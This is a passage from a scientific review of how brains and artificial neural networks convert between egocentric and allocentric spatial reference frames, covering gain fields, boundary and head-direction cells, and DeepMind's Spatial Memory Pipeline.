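Here r_i is the unit's preferred retinal position, e_i is the eye position at which its gain is half its maximum, and σ and t set the widths of the two curves. The horizontal eye angle is written e_x to distinguish it from the constant e. The simulation had 121 such units and two output neurons trained to read them by weighted sums. One output had a bell-shaped receptive field fixed to the retina, and the other had one fixed to the head. Training continued until the average error was below 5% of the maximum output.

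The same 121 units therefore supported both frames, and Pouget and Sejnowski conclude that calling them either retinal or head-centred is arbitrary. They contrast this with an earlier proposal in which each neuron's activity is proportional to the object's head-centred position along one preferred direction. That proposal predicts receptive fields that slope steadily across the retina, but most recorded fields are bell-shaped. It also predicts that a neuron whose receptive field lies to the right will respond more when the eyes turn right, but some neurons do the opposite.

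The shape of the gain fields affects which head-centred responses a weighted sum of units can produce. If every gain field were a perfect plane, any weighted sum would have the form A(r) + e · B(r), so for an object at a fixed retinal position r, the output would change linearly with eye position e. But the response of a neuron tuned to one head-centred region should rise and then fall as eye movements carry the object's head-centred position through that region. Planar gain fields can therefore approximate such a response only over small eye movements, while S-shaped gain fields with different midpoints can approximate it over a wide range. Pouget and Sejnowski point out that experimenters had sampled gain fields at only nine eye positions, which is too few to distinguish a plane from a gentle S-shape. Some published gain fields do appear to level off, as S-shaped ones would.

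This flexibility requires many neurons. The 121 units cover every combination of 11 retinal positions and 11 eye positions, for horizontal angles only. At the same density, including vertical angles takes 11⁴ = 14,641 units, and adding the two angles of the head on the trunk takes 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. *Bridging Conflicting Views on Eye Position Signals* (Stocks and Hamker, 2025) describes a model of area LIP that uses maps of 40 × 40 = 1,600 neurons for a single spatial dimension. With two dimensions at the same density, each map would need 2.56 million. The number needed depends on what the readout has to do. Zipser and Andersen's network handled both dimensions with nine hidden units when its output only had to rise steadily with position.

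Brain imaging offers some support for mixed codes in people. *Neural Encoding of Direction and Distance across Reference Frames* (2024) reports that activity patterns in parts of the parietal and premotor cortex reflected a reach target's distance in both gaze-centred and body-centred frames during early planning. But separate populations of neurons, one for each frame, could produce the same result.

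### Gain fields for reaching

The fact that a network could use gain fields doesn't show that brains do. They might be a by-product of posture signals that happen to reach visual neurons. Chang, Papadimitriou and Snyder, in *Using a Compound Gain Field to Compute a Reach Plan* (2009), found a pattern that would be surprising on that view. They recorded from the parietal reach region, which is more active when a monkey plans a reach than when it plans an eye movement. To turn a target's position relative to the gaze into its position relative to the hand, the brain needs the distance between gaze and hand:

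target from hand = target from gaze + (gaze position − hand position)

The team varied the starting positions of the eyes and the hand separately and measured how each scaled the neurons' responses. In the 103 neurons that their model described best, the two gain fields tended to be similar in size and opposite in sign, with a correlation of −0.61. Their sizes differed significantly in only four neurons. If a neuron's gain changes by +a for each degree of gaze and −a for each degree of hand position, its total gain is a × (gaze − hand), and the difference between gaze and hand position is the one quantity that the conversion requires.

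This is good evidence that the gain fields are organised for reaching, but it is correlational, because the experiment did not alter a gain field and check whether the reach became inaccurate.

### Are there explicit head-centred neurons?

Andersen and Zipser had never found a neuron in area 7a that responded to one head-centred location at every eye position. They suggested that the network's output units might correspond to neurons in another area, or to no neurons. A population with gain fields could drive the muscles directly, and the head-centred position would then be evident only from where the eye or finger pointed.

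Later experiments did find some head-centred neurons. Navarro and colleagues review a study of the parieto-occipital area in which 11% of neurons had receptive fields that did not fully follow the eyes, and six neurons were clearly head-centred. In a separate study of LIP, 33% of visual neurons were eye-centred, 18% were head-centred, and the other 49% fitted neither frame.

Two-dimensional mapping has since made the case for LIP look weaker. Yang and colleagues found average shift indices of 0.68 in LIP and 0.65 in the frontal eye fields. An index of 1 means that a receptive field moves fully with the eyes, and 0 means that it stays fixed to the head. When they defined each receptive field more narrowly, by its strongest responses, both averages rose to about 0.73. They conclude that these areas must rely mainly on gain fields for any head-centred code.

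Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons why other teams found more head-centred neurons. Their monkeys could ignore the flashed squares, but the monkeys in one earlier study had to look at each target, and attention may strengthen head-centred coding. That study also included sounds, whose direction the brain first registers relative to the head.

The simplest model cannot explain the partial shifts. In that model, a unit adds separate retinal and eye inputs, giving a response of S(f(r) + g(e)), so its peak cannot move at all. Partial shifts can arise in a model with feedback, in which head-centred neurons send signals back to the units that feed them. The balance between retinal and head-centred input then determines how far each field shifts. Yang and colleagues think that feedback from the ventral intraparietal area, where other teams have reported head-centred neurons, could explain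 their results. But they find this arrangement puzzling, because if gain fields already give the ventral intraparietal area a fully head-centred code, it isn't clear what slightly shifted fields in LIP would add.

### Do gain fields update in time?

A gain field is only useful if it reflects where the eyes are now. Suppose the eyes have just moved from 0 to 20 degrees right, and an object appears 10 degrees to the right of the new gaze. Its head-centred angle is 30 degrees, but a population whose gain fields still reflect the old eye position would encode it as 10 degrees.

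In 2012, Xu and colleagues reported that the effect of eye position on LIP responses to a flashed target was unreliable for at least 150 milliseconds after a saccade. *The Need for Speed* (2012), a commentary on their experiment, concludes that gain fields update too slowly to help compute the targets of upcoming saccades. Xu and colleagues proposed that gain fields instead help recalibrate a faster signal, the corollary discharge, an internal copy of the command to move the eyes.

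The delay matters most for rapid sequences of eye movements. A typical fixation lasts about 300 milliseconds, so a signal that becomes reliable after 150 milliseconds could still guide a reach that starts later in the fixation.

Other recordings suggest that eye-position signals are faster. In *Dynamics of Eye-Position Signals in the Dorsal Visual System*, Morris, Kubischik and colleagues (2012) recorded 290 neurons in four visual areas, including LIP, while monkeys moved their eyes in near darkness. For each saccade, they took the average activity of neurons whose firing rose and subtracted the average activity of neurons whose firing fell. The resulting signal began to shift less than 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved and became accurate 10 to 150 milliseconds after they stopped.

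Morris and colleagues also used this signal to predict where people would see a brief flash. The predicted errors resembled people's actual errors, such as seeing a flash displaced in the direction of a saccade about to begin. This suggests that perception uses the signal, including its errors, although the fit depended on an assumed visual delay that the team could adjust. In a second experiment with larger saccades, the signal in LIP did lag until after the movement, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues found.

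Graf and Andersen (2014) replied to the objection in *Inferring eye position from populations of lateral intraparietal neurons* by decoding eye position from 343 LIP neurons. Monkeys made saccades between points on a grid, and a statistical decoder estimated the eye's starting position, the saccade's direction and the eye's final position. The decoder predicted all three accurately before, during and after the saccade, and it did nearly as well with 20 well-chosen neurons as with many more.

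These results contradict Xu and colleagues less directly than they appear to. Graf and Andersen explain that LIP holds both the current eye position and the direction of the planned saccade, which together predict where the eyes will land. A decoder can therefore find the new eye position in the population even if the gain fields that scale visual responses still reflect the old one.

Stocks and Hamker built a model in which both findings hold. Some of its LIP neurons receive a signal from sensors in the eye muscles 120 to 250 milliseconds late. Others receive a corollary discharge that starts to build up 50 milliseconds before the saccade. The gain fields of the first group update late, as Xu and colleagues observed, but a linear decoder with fixed weights can track the eyes through the whole movement by combining both groups. However, the simulated saccades were all 20 degrees to the right.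 A decoder can track a single repeated movement using only the time since the saccade began, so the test doesn't show that the same weights would work for other saccades.

The delay may also occur only in certain areas. *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion* (2016) reports that responses in the medial superior temporal area, which processes visual motion, reflected the new eye position almost as soon as the eyes arrived. Gain fields there could convert retinal positions immediately after a saccade, even if those in LIP cannot.

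## Egocentric and allocentric cells in animal brains

A monkey in a chair with its head held still needs to correct only for its eye movements, but an animal that walks around must also allow for changes in its heading and position. Since the 1970s, neuroscientists have studied how it does this by recording single neurons in freely moving animals, mostly rats. The best-known of these neurons have allocentric tuning. Most reports of neurons tuned to the egocentric bearing of walls, objects or goals date from 2017 or later.

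### Allocentric cells

*The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* (Bermudez-Contreras, Clark and Wilber, 2020) places most allocentric cells in the hippocampus and nearby areas. The table shows what makes each type fire, and whether its firing changes when the animal turns on the spot or walks elsewhere without turning. The last row describes an egocentric type for comparison.

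| Cell type | Fires when | Changes with a turn | Changes with a walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place cell | the animal is in one part of the environment | no | yes |
| Grid cell | the animal is at any of many points that form a hexagonal pattern | no | yes |
| Head direction cell | the head points in one world-fixed direction | yes | no |
| Border cell | the animal is next to a particular wall | no | yes |
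| Boundary vector cell | a wall lies at a given distance in a given world-fixed direction | no | yes |
| Object vector cell | the animal is at a given distance and world-fixed direction from an object | no | yes |
| Egocentric boundary cell | a wall lies at a given distance and egocentric bearing | yes | yes |

Border cells and boundary vector cells overlap. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (2026) distinguishes them by how far from a wall they fire. Classical border cells fire close to it, while boundary vector cells can fire some distance away. Long and colleagues report in their prefrontal paper that 52 of the 69 border cells in the study that first described them fired along a single wall.

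Neuroscientists call boundary vector cells allocentric, but only the axes of their frame are fixed to the world. A cell that fires when a wall is 20 cm to the east encodes the wall's position relative to the animal, as in the intermediate frame "3 east and 4 north of me". Its firing also narrows down where the animal can be, because the cell fires only when the animal is 20 cm west of a wall. A few such cells, tuned to different walls, can together identify the animal's location.

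### Cells tuned to a wall on one side

*The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* explains why researchers expected to find egocentric boundary cells. The senses register a wall's position relative to the animal, so areas between the sensory cortex and the hippocampus should contain neurons that respond to walls at particular egocentric bearings. Researchers first reported such neurons in the lateral entorhinal cortex, and soon after in the striatum and the retrosplenial and postrhinal cortices.

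In three of the main studies, rats searched for scattered food in a square box. The table gives each team's count of egocentric boundary cells. A bearing of 0 degrees is straight ahead, and 90 degrees is directly to one side.

| Study | Area | Egocentric cells | Preferred bearings | Preferred distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinman and colleagues | dorsomedial striatum | 171 of 939 (18%) | peaks at 68° on one side and 112° on the other | peaks at 6.4, 13.5 and 25.6 cm |
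| Alexander and colleagues | retrosplenial cortex | 134 of 555 (24%) | peaks at 108° left and 111° right | mostly near, some beyond the reach of the whiskers |
| van Wijngaarden and colleagues | retrosplenial cortex | 190 of 5,415 (3.5%) | averages of 41° left and 114° right, by hemisphere | mostly about 5 cm, some up to 20 cm |

The two retrosplenial figures differ so much largely because the teams counted differently. Alexander and colleagues tested directly for egocentric tuning, and their 134 cells include any that passed with either head direction or movement direction as the axis. Van Wijngaarden and colleagues first selected 485 cells that fired around the whole edge of the box, then tested which of those preferred a bearing. Another 476 cells preferred a bearing but weren't border cells by their definition. The location of the electrodes matters too. Alexander and colleagues classed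 39% of neurons in the upper, dysgranular part of the retrosplenial cortex as egocentric boundary cells, but 10% in the granular part.

In both retrosplenial studies, cells tended to prefer walls on the side of the body opposite their hemisphere. The tendency was moderate in Alexander and colleagues' data, where 59% of right-hemisphere cells preferred the left and 69% of left-hemisphere cells preferred the right.

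Striatal egocentric cells kept the same preferred bearing and distance when Hinman and colleagues moved rats to a new box in a new room, and changing the pattern on the walls didn't affect them either. Place cells typically change their firing locations between rooms. This difference makes sense because a wall can be close on the left in any room, whereas a location in one room has no counterpart in another.

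The striatal cells followed the rat's direction of movement more closely than its head direction, while the retrosplenial cells followed head direction more closely. A code based on direction of movement would suit the striatum's role in choosing actions.

### Centres, objects and goals

Some neurons in the postrhinal cortex seem to fire according to the bearing of the centre of the box relative to the animal. Nothing visible marks the centre, so these neurons may respond to an average over all the walls. LaChance and Hasselmo studied the postrhinal and retrosplenial cortices in the same six rats and found egocentric bearing tuning in 85 of 283 postrhinal neurons (30%) and 210 of 519 retrosplenial neurons (40%).

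They used the symmetry of the square to find out what the cells respond to. Because each side of a square looks like the others, a cell that responds to the nearest wall or corner should repeat its firing pattern every 90 degrees, while a cell that responds to the whole layout need not. This repetition was strong in 52% of the retrosplenial egocentric cells but only 7% of the postrhinal ones. The result agrees with their test in an L-shaped box, where retrosplenial firing followed the nearby walls and postrhinal firing followed the space as a whole.

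Retrosplenial cells also fired more near the walls that turned the square into an L, whichever shape the rats were used to. Postrhinal cells fired more there only in rats used to the square, so novelty may explain part of their response. Firing did not change overall in 64 grid cells in and beside the medial entorhinal cortex.

Cheng Wang, Xiaojing Chen and others in James Knierim's laboratory discovered cells in the lateral entorhinal cortex that are tuned to the direction of things such as walls, objects and goals relative to the animal (Kavli JHU, *Lateral Entorhinal Cortex encodes an egocentric perspective of objects in the environment*). The finding suggested that the lateral entorhinal cortex supplies egocentric information about the contents of a scene, while the medial entorhinal cortex supplies an allocentric map.

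Lesions separate the two frames less clearly. Kuruvilla, Wilson and Ainge (2020), in *Lateral entorhinal cortex lesions impair both egocentric and allocentric object–place associations*, found that damage to the lateral entorhinal cortex in rats impaired memory for where objects were in both frames. Allocentric memory might depend on egocentric input from this area, or the damage might remove information about the objects that the animal needs in either frame.

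Sarel and colleagues (2017) recorded hippocampal neurons in bats flying towards a landing place. Some neurons fired according to the goal's direction relative to the bat's heading, and many still did when the goal was hidden, so the bat must have relied on memory. Egocentric tuning occurs even in the hippocampus, the structure best known for place cells.

### Recordings from people

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, which lets researchers record single human neurons. In *A neural code for egocentric spatial maps in the human medial temporal lobe*, Kunz, Brandt and colleagues (2021) recorded 729 neurons in 14 patients who moved through a virtual environment and tried to remember where eight objects belonged.

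The team tested whether each neuron's firing depended on the bearing to any cluster of points in a grid of possible reference points. One neuron fired most when a point in the north-east of the environment was about 45 degrees to the right. Of 729 neurons, 90 (12%) passed the test. About 36 (5%) would pass by chance, so many of the 90 may be false positives. The evidence is much stronger in the parahippocampal cortex, where 28% of 65 neurons passed.

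The reference points lay throughout the environment, with more near the centre than an even spread would give. Cells with central reference points tended to fire most when the point was ahead of or behind the patient, while cells with outlying reference points shared no preferred bearing. Of the 90 cells, 32 were also tuned to a particular combination of bearing and distance. Another 78 neurons had an allocentric response, firing for one direction of movement in the environment regardless of the patient's position.

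"Heading" in this experiment means heading in the virtual environment, since the patients moved through it without walking. The recordings therefore can't show how signals from real head turns would combine with the cells' firing.

Brain imaging also provides evidence for both frames. *A Goal Direction Signal in the Human Entorhinal/Subicular Region* (2015) reports that activity in the entorhinal/subicular region reflected the world-fixed direction of a goal, while activity in the precuneus, in the parietal cortex, reflected the goal's egocentric direction. The parietal and retrosplenial results in *Disentangling reference frames in the neural compass* were also egocentric.

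### A circuit that turns the scene by the heading

Byrne, Becker and Burgess proposed in 2007 how a brain could connect the two kinds of cell. Bicanski and Burgess (2018), in *A neural-level model of spatial memory and imagery*, extended their simulation from empty rooms to rooms with objects. During perception, it works as follows:

1. A "parietal window" represents the space around the agent. Each of its neurons stands for a wall at one distance and one egocentric bearing. Walls in the 180 degrees in front of the agent activate the matching neurons.
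2. A ring of head direction cells signals the current heading.
3. The retrosplenial stage has 20 sublayers, one for every 18 degrees of heading. Each contains a full copy of the boundary vector cells. The head direction cells activate the sublayer for the current heading, and inhibition silences the others.
4. The connections into each sublayer turn the scene by that sublayer's heading. In the north sublayer, "right" connects to "east". In the south sublayer, "right" connects to "west".
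5. The active sublayer drives boundary vector cells in the medial temporal lobe, the part of the brain that includes the hippocampus. These cells drive place cells.

Suppose the agent faces south with a wall 30 cm to its right. The south sublayer maps "right" to "west", so the boundary vector cell for "30 cm west" fires. If the agent turns to face north, the wall is on its left. The north sublayer maps "left" to "west", so the same cell fires.

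A retrosplenial cell in this model fires only when a wall is in the right place and the agent has the right heading, so it in effect multiplies the two signals, as parietal gain fields do with eye position. This requires 20 copies of the whole population. The circuit carries out only the rotation in the conversion formula and doesn't need to add the agent's position, because boundary vector cells still represent walls relative to the agent. Place cells then recover the position from the distances to several walls.

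Objects have their own parietal window neurons and object vector cells but share the retrosplenial circuit. Neurons in the perirhinal cortex, rather than any of these cells, identify which object is present. The model attends to one object at a time so that it doesn't attach an identity to the wrong location.

The same connections work in reverse when the agent remembers a scene. A cue for an object reactivates the place cells that were active when the agent stored it. These cells in turn reactivate the boundary and object vector cells, and the retrosplenial stage turns the result back into an egocentric view. Connections in the unused direction drop to 5% of their strength. In one simulation, the agent passed an object ahead and to its left while walking south. When it later imagined passing the same spot from another direction, the object correctly appeared ahead and to its right, a view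 the agent had never had.

Bicanski and Burgess also removed the head direction input. The simulated agent could no longer store where objects were or turn its old memories into a view. People with damage to the brain circuit that carries head direction signals do develop amnesia, although, as Bicanski and Burgess acknowledge, that circuit contains many other kinds of cell. Some human evidence supports the retrosplenial stage too. *Neural responses in retrosplenial cortex associated with environmental alterations* notes that people with damage there can have difficulty working out the direction from one landmark to another.

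### Predicted cells and later recordings

The model's best prediction is boundary vector cells, which were in an early version from 2000 and 2001. Researchers reported them in the rat's subiculum, next to the hippocampus, in 2009. The model also predicted egocentric boundary cells in the parietal window before they were recorded, and Hinman and colleagues present their striatal cells as consistent with that prediction. Object vector cells are a weaker success, because researchers had already reported similar cells in 2013 and 2017.

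The egocentric cells were more widespread than the model suggested. Alexander and colleagues found them in the posterior parietal cortex, as expected, but also in the secondary motor cortex, where they made up 21 of 56 neurons. They found no egocentric tuning in the medial entorhinal cortex.

Long, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Allocentric and egocentric spatial representations coexist in rodent medial entorhinal cortex*, found egocentric cells in that region. Of the 976 neurons they recorded in five rats, 32.5% were head direction cells, 23.6% were tuned to the bearing of the box's centre, and 27.8% were egocentric boundary cells. The last two groups are largely the same neurons, since tuning to the centre is hard to separate from tuning to the walls in a small square box. Centre-bearing cells made up 27.9% of neurons in the deep layers but only 9.5% in the superficial ones, and the team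 suggests that earlier studies missed them by recording mainly from the superficial layers.

Removing the walls disrupted the firing of these cells, while grid cells kept their pattern. A related group of cells, tuned to distance from the centre, changed their firing about twice as steeply with distance in a box 1 metre wide as in one 1.5 metres wide. Their firing therefore seems to depend on distance relative to the size of the box.

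Long and colleagues rotated the box by 45 degrees, but the head direction cells' preferred directions turned with it, so an allocentric cell anchored to the box would have behaved the same way as an egocentric one. The rotation was less informative than in Hinman and colleagues' striatal study, where head direction cells stayed aligned with the room. Long and colleagues' evidence for egocentric tuning comes instead from the bearing measurements and statistical models.

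The model also predicted the intermediate cells of its retrosplenial stage, which respond to a wall and a heading together. Candidates are now common. Long and colleagues found 89 entorhinal neurons (9%) tuned to both head direction and the bearing of the centre. LaChance and Hasselmo found head direction tuning in 33% of their retrosplenial egocentric cells and 60% of their postrhinal ones. However, the model requires cells that come close to multiplying the effects of the two variables, and these percentages may include cells that only add them.

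### Which frame comes first?

Van Wijngaarden and colleagues argue that retrosplenial border cells get their information from the allocentric map, whereas on the usual account egocentric information from the senses builds that map. To test this, they silenced the medial entorhinal cortex in three ways and measured how border-like the retrosplenial cells remained. They scored each cell by how much of its firing would have to be moved across the floor plan, and how far, to match a template with firing all along the edge. A higher score therefore means a worse match, and cells had to score below 0.191 to count as border cells.

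| What the team silenced | Retrosplenial border cells | Average score before | Average score during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial entorhinal neurons, with a drug | 102 | 0.181 | 0.186 |
| Their axon endings in the retrosplenial cortex, with light | 34 | 0.187 | 0.203 |
| The entorhinal neurons that project there, with light | 141 | 0.184 | 0.192 |

All three changes were statistically significant. Head direction cells in the retrosplenial cortex kept their tuning, so their signal probably comes from elsewhere. Silencing the retrosplenial cortex with the drug instead caused no change in 83 entorhinal border cells.

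The effects are small. In comments eLife published with van Wijngaarden and colleagues' paper, the reviewers called the drug experiment's results "rather mild" and pointed out that the average cell would still have qualified as a border cell. The team replied that it had silenced only part of the area. Of 44 neurons recorded near the injection, 26 slowed to about half their normal firing rate. The team also accepted that other areas, such as the subiculum, might supply boundary information. The paper's abstract now describes the retrosplenial cells as "affected by" entorhinal input rather than as requiring it.

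The score measures firing along the edge of the box, not a cell's preferred bearing to the wall, and more thorough silencing wouldn't solve that problem. Only 190 of the 485 border cells had a significant egocentric bearing. The experiment shows that entorhinal input sharpens border firing in the retrosplenial cortex, but it doesn't directly show that an allocentric signal became an egocentric one.

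Another difficulty is that the entorhinal neurons the virus marked as projecting to the retrosplenial cortex were in the deep layers, where Long and colleagues later found most of the egocentric cells. Silencing those neurons may therefore have removed egocentric input as well as allocentric input. Long and colleagues also looked for pairs of neurons in which one reliably fired just after the other, a sign of a direct connection. Of 124 pairs, 4 ran from allocentric to egocentric cells and 6 ran in the opposite direction.

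Other results from van Wijngaarden and colleagues make a purely sensory origin less likely. Their retrosplenial border cells kept firing in darkness and after the team trimmed the rats' whiskers. Most kept firing at the edge when the team replaced the walls with a drop. The cells did not start firing around an object placed in the middle of the box, though neurons in the whisker area of the sensory cortex did respond to objects. The retrosplenial cells also fired about 200 milliseconds before the rat turned. Cells in the right hemisphere, which tended to prefer walls on the left, fired before right turns, as they would if they helped the rat steer away from the wall.

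The conversion model allows for both directions, but the silencing result doesn't fully fit it. When a rat is perceiving its surroundings, as it does while foraging, information in the model flows mainly from the parietal window through the retrosplenial cortex to the map. Silencing the retrosplenial cortex should therefore have disturbed allocentric boundary cells. It may have done so in the subiculum, where the team didn't record. The entorhinal border cells could also have used other inputs, such as those from the postrhinal cortex.

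An animal needs to convert egocentric representations into allocentric ones and back, and the anatomy suggests that egocentric cells help with both. The postrhinal cortex receives strong sensory input and projects to the hippocampal region, so its egocentric cells could help build the allocentric map. The striatum receives input from the entorhinal and retrosplenial cortices but, as Hinman and colleagues point out, doesn't project directly back to them. Its egocentric cells are therefore more likely to use the map, or bypass it, than to help build it.

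### Mixed tuning and the idea of a continuum

Some researchers see egocentric and allocentric coding as two ends of a continuum. Bermudez-Contreras and colleagues place brain areas along a spectrum according to how many cells of each kind they contain. An area in the middle could still consist entirely of cells with one clear frame each, some egocentric and others allocentric.

LaChance and Hasselmo found that the strength of neurons' tuning to bearing, head direction, distance and speed varied "along a continuum" from none to strong. They suggest that the neurons that pass a statistical test may not be distinct cell types. If so, figures such as 24% or 30% partly reflect where each team set its threshold, and small differences between brain areas don't mean much.

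Many cells carry information in both frames. Of the 90 egocentric cells that Kunz and colleagues found in humans, 31 were also tuned to the patient's location or direction in the environment. Two statistical analyses in rats seem to disagree about how common purely egocentric cells are. Long and colleagues could reproduce the firing of their entorhinal egocentric cells from egocentric variables alone, while LaChance and Hasselmo's model classified many postrhinal and retrosplenial egocentric cells as also tuned to head direction. The brain areas differ, but the two results could be compatible even for a single cell, because egocentric variables may reproduce a cell's firing well even if it also fires slightly more when the animal faces one direction.

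A cell with mixed tuning belongs fully to both frames, unlike a cell whose frame lies halfway between them. For example, when an animal faces north, a wall on its right is also a wall to its east, so a cell that fires in this situation can be described in either frame. Later neurons can read either frame from a population of such cells. The conversion model requires these cells, so finding many of them is not evidence against separate egocentric and allocentric codes at either end of the circuit.

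### Are the allocentric cells really egocentric?

The recordings give some support to Filimon's suggestion that every spatial representation may depend on an egocentric one. Boundary vector cells still encode the positions of boundaries with the animal as the origin, and LaChance and Hasselmo's test with two identical white cards showed that some apparent head direction cells depend partly on the bearing of a landmark.

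But the entorhinal head direction cells in that test kept a single preferred direction, which is hard to explain if they only tracked the bearing of a card. A place cell that fires at one spot whichever way the rat faces also encodes an allocentric location, however the brain computed it. Filimon's argument is stronger for human imagination, and recordings from foraging rats can't show how people picture a place.

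## Spatial units in networks trained on first-person input

The silencing experiments in the retrosplenial cortex showed how hard it is to find out which signals an animal's allocentric cells depend on. In an artificial network, researchers choose the inputs. If the network receives only first-person images and information about its own movements, any world-fixed code inside it must come from training or from its architecture.

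### The Spatial Memory Pipeline

*A model of egocentric to allocentric understanding in mammalian brains* (Uria, Ibarz and colleagues, 2020) describes the Spatial Memory Pipeline, a network of this kind from DeepMind. It processes what a simulated rat sees and how the rat moves as it explores a room. The network has three recurrent modules. The units in each module feed back into it, so its state carries over from one time step to the next. The module sizes below come from *The Spatial Memory Pipeline*, the analysis code DeepMind released in 2022.

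| Part | Units | Self-motion input | Typical spatial unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-only module | 32 | turning speed | head direction |
| Full-motion module | 128 | turning speed and forward speed | egocentric boundary |
| No-motion module | 128 | none | boundary vector |
| Memory | over 500 slots | none | place-like |

Each memory slot stores one past view together with the states the modules had at the time. *Generating Spatial Embeddings by Integrating Agent Motion and Optimizing a Predictive Objective* (2022), a patent application for the method, outlines how the slots supply a training signal:

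1. The modules update their states from the latest movement.
2. The network compares these states with the ones stored in each slot, which gives every slot a predicted score.
3. It compares the current image with the view stored in each slot, which gives every slot a target score.
4. Training adjusts the modules' weights to reduce the difference between the two sets of scores.

Suppose the memory holds views of a doorway, a poster and a corner. The current image matches the poster at 80% and the corner at 20%, but the modules' states match the two equally. Training then changes the weights so that the same movements would lead to a state closer to the one stored with the poster. The network only has to predict which stored views the next image will resemble, without generating the image or reporting a coordinate.

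A module that adds up movements also adds up their errors, so its state drifts. At each time step, the network has a 10% chance of correcting this drift. When it does, the current image reactivates the slots it matches, and the network combines the module states stored in those slots with the present ones. This happens about 50 times in a run of 500 steps. The chance of going 20 steps without a correction is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the modules often have to add up movements for a while without visual correction.

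### Why the modules use different frames

The self-motion inputs largely explain the reference frames. Turning speed is enough to update a heading but provides no information about position, so the turn-only module can track little besides heading.

Forward speed and turning speed are enough to update an egocentric position. If a wall corner is a distance a ahead and l to the left, a step forward of length d changes a to a − d. A left turn through an angle φ applies the rotation from the conversion formula, with φ in place of the heading. Neither update requires the heading. Updating a world-fixed position does, because the same step changes x by d · cos(heading) and y by d · sin(heading). The full-motion module would have to compute the heading and then multiply d by its cosine and sine, so an egocentric code is easier to maintain.

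The no-motion module cannot register a turn until a correction arrives, so between corrections it works best by holding a quantity that changes slowly. Because turning on the spot leaves boundary vector activity unchanged, a boundary vector code needs less updating than an egocentric one. Navarro and colleagues' model of eye movements relied on the same principle.

This account is an inference from the wiring, and it qualifies the paper's main claim. Uria and colleagues write that predicting visual input was sufficient to produce the spatial units, but they also report that a single module with all the velocity inputs did not develop the full range of them. The full range therefore also depended on the designers' choice of which module received which signal.

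### Classifying and counting the units

DeepMind's code analyses 800 runs of 500 steps each and gives each of the 288 module units three scores, one for head direction and two for boundaries. The head direction score comes from the unit's average activity in 20 bins of heading. The boundary scores come from two firing maps of distance and direction to the walls, one with directions fixed to the world and one rotated by the rat's heading. Each score is a mean resultant length, which the code divides by the unit's total activity so that it lies between 0 and 1.

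A unit counts as a head direction, egocentric boundary or boundary vector unit if the relevant score exceeds the 99th percentile of scores from shuffled data. A unit can have more than one label. The code also counts how many of the units that pass the egocentric test score higher on the allocentric map. It plots examples of place-like responses from the memory slots but doesn't run them through this classifier.

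To shuffle their data when testing for egocentric boundary cells, Alexander and colleagues slid each neuron's spikes along the recording, whereas DeepMind's code scrambles the order of the bins in the finished tuning curve. A smooth curve easily scores higher than scrambled versions of itself. For example, a unit whose activity follows 1 + a · cos(heading) scores a/2, and the 99th percentile of its scrambled scores is about 0.35a, so it would pass for any positive a if it were compared only with its own shuffles. The code avoids this by pooling the scrambled scores of all the units, but the threshold then depends on how sharply tuned the whole population is, and the same unit could pass in one network and fail in another. Percentages from this test therefore aren't comparable with the 18% or 24% that experimenters found in rats.

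### New rooms, rewards and the reviewers

Uria and colleagues report that the units kept their responses when the environment changed, including when the network was moved to unfamiliar rooms. They then gave the network's output to a reinforcement learning agent, which reused behaviour it had learned in earlier rooms and adapted quickly to new ones. An allocentric code could plausibly help here because a unit for "wall close to the east" can mean the same thing in every room, even though the images change with the decoration.

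eLife published two anonymous reviews with the preprint. One reviewer accepted that the network could support reinforcement learning and generalise, but pointed out that nobody had tested whether its spatial tuning was responsible. The reviewer proposed replacing the modules with artificial units that have the same tuning curves and nothing else. The tuning would be enough if the agent performed equally well, but if it performed worse, it must have been using other information in the modules.

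The same reviewer asked for evidence of what happens when corrections come at every step or once in 100 steps, which Uria and colleagues had not shown. They also had not compared the full network with one that lacks the no-motion module. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether the boundary vector units improve prediction or only make the network look more like a hippocampus.

The other reviewer's objections concern the comparison with brains:

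- Rat pups have rudimentary head direction signals before their eyes open, so images can't be what first produces them.
- Mature head direction signals precede boundary vector cells by more than a week, but the network learns both at once.
- Boundary vector cells respond immediately in a room of a new shape, whereas the network has to train on a set of shapes first.
- The modules learn in parallel, which implies that destroying the head direction cells would leave boundary vector cells intact.

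The last objection is the most useful because it separates this network from the model of Bicanski and Burgess, in which boundary vector cells depend on the heading signal during perception. The reviewer thinks the network's prediction is very unlikely, partly because head direction, boundary vector and place cells rotate together in experiments. But the network could also produce this result, since all three modules are corrected using the same stored views and rotating the landmarks could realign them together. A better test would be to remove the head direction signal while recording boundary vector cells.

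Uria and colleagues claim one match in wiring as well as tuning, between how the network tracks and stabilises its heading and known connections in the brain. To see how images affect the heading, they fed the turn-only module corrections from 512 images of the training room. According to the first reviewer, this shows how the module responds to selected images, but not whether an image taken facing north moves it to "north", or what happens when the image and the current heading disagree.

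### Networks that receive a world frame

Some well-known networks with grid-like units had to do much less conversion from egocentric to allocentric coordinates. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) gave a recurrent network the speed and direction of a simulated animal at each step and trained it to output the animal's x and y coordinates. The network developed grid-like and border-like units, but the task already supplied an allocentric frame, since the input direction and the output coordinates were both defined relative to the world.

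Two details of the simulation limit what we can learn from its units. The simulated animal's head always pointed the way it was moving, so a unit tuned to head direction would be identical to one tuned to movement direction. In rats the two directions can differ, and striatal boundary cells follow a different one from retrosplenial boundary cells. The second limitation is that when a step would have taken the animal through a wall, the program drew new directions until one kept it inside. The animal therefore sampled headings unevenly near the walls, the same bias that distorts firing maps in mice.

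In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino and colleagues (2018) gave a network egocentric inputs, forward speed and turning speed, and it had to work out its heading. But they trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head direction cells, so the training targets supplied the allocentric frame. Grid-like units emerged between the inputs and outputs. This is good evidence that a network can learn to convert egocentric input to an allocentric representation when its training targets are already allocentric. Animals don't get such targets, so a network that has to predict only its own views is a more demanding test.

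Banino and colleagues went further than most in testing whether the grid-like units mattered for navigation. They built the trained network into a navigating agent. *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, DeepMind's own account of the work, reports that silencing these units made the agent navigate worse.

### Predicting the next image

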